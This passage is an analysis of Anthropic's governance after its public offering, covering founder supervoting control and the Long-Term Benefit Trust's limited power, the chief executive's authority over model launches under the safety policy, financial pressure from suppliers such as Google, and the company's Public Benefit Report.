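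The founders may also be able to remove the trust's protection. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms the company hadn't published. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders leave.

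Ordinary investors can do little if the trust fails to do its job. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund own about a third of the company in nonvoting Class N shares, leaving at most about 12 billion voting shares. Ten percent of those would cost about $128 billion at the November 30 price. Buying every share in Anthropic's $81 billion public offering would probably not have been enough to reach 10%.

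### What the founders can do with their control

Anthropic's founders can accept lower profits without fearing that shareholders will replace them. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' special voting power was meant to insulate them from outside pressure. The company's public benefit status also gives its directors legal cover. A board like this can approve a training delay, as Anthropic's leaders did in November, without asking investors first.

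Investors don't seem to have discounted Anthropic's shares much for its public benefit status. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might, but buyers paid more than the company's own price range.

The founders could use the same votes to release a model after too little testing. Under Anthropic's safety policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to proceed. The policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose similar risks anyway. This exception matters because a company in a race is likely to find that argument attractive. In other cases, the power to delay a launch rests with a chief executive who also runs the business that needs the revenue.

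A company protected from shareholder pressure can still face pressure from suppliers and lenders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets. Google has no vote at Anthropic, but a long delay that reduced sales could make Google's money harder to get. Zinner reports that $10 billion of Google's financing remained available after Google bought shares in November, and notes that there is no evidence suppliers have used their contracts to pressure Anthropic.

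Including a private sale of shares to suppliers, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. That would cover its commitments for about 20 months at the rate due over the next year, longer than the public offering alone would have allowed. Anthropic can afford a six-week delay, but it might not be able to afford a much longer one.

The founders' beliefs matter more under this structure than they would if shareholders could control the company. Amodei thinks AI could destroy humanity, which is a reason to slow down, but his company tells investors that its success depends on having the most capable models. A founder who believes a careful company has to stay ahead can race without pressure from Wall Street, and would need the special share only to stop investors from objecting to the cost.

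Outsiders have few ways to check which belief is guiding a decision. Anthropic (2026) has published a Public Benefit Report and promises one every year, more often than Delaware law requires. The report sets five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the trust. Because the company chose the goals and assessed its own progress, the trustees' commentary is most likely to contain criticism that management would not have written.
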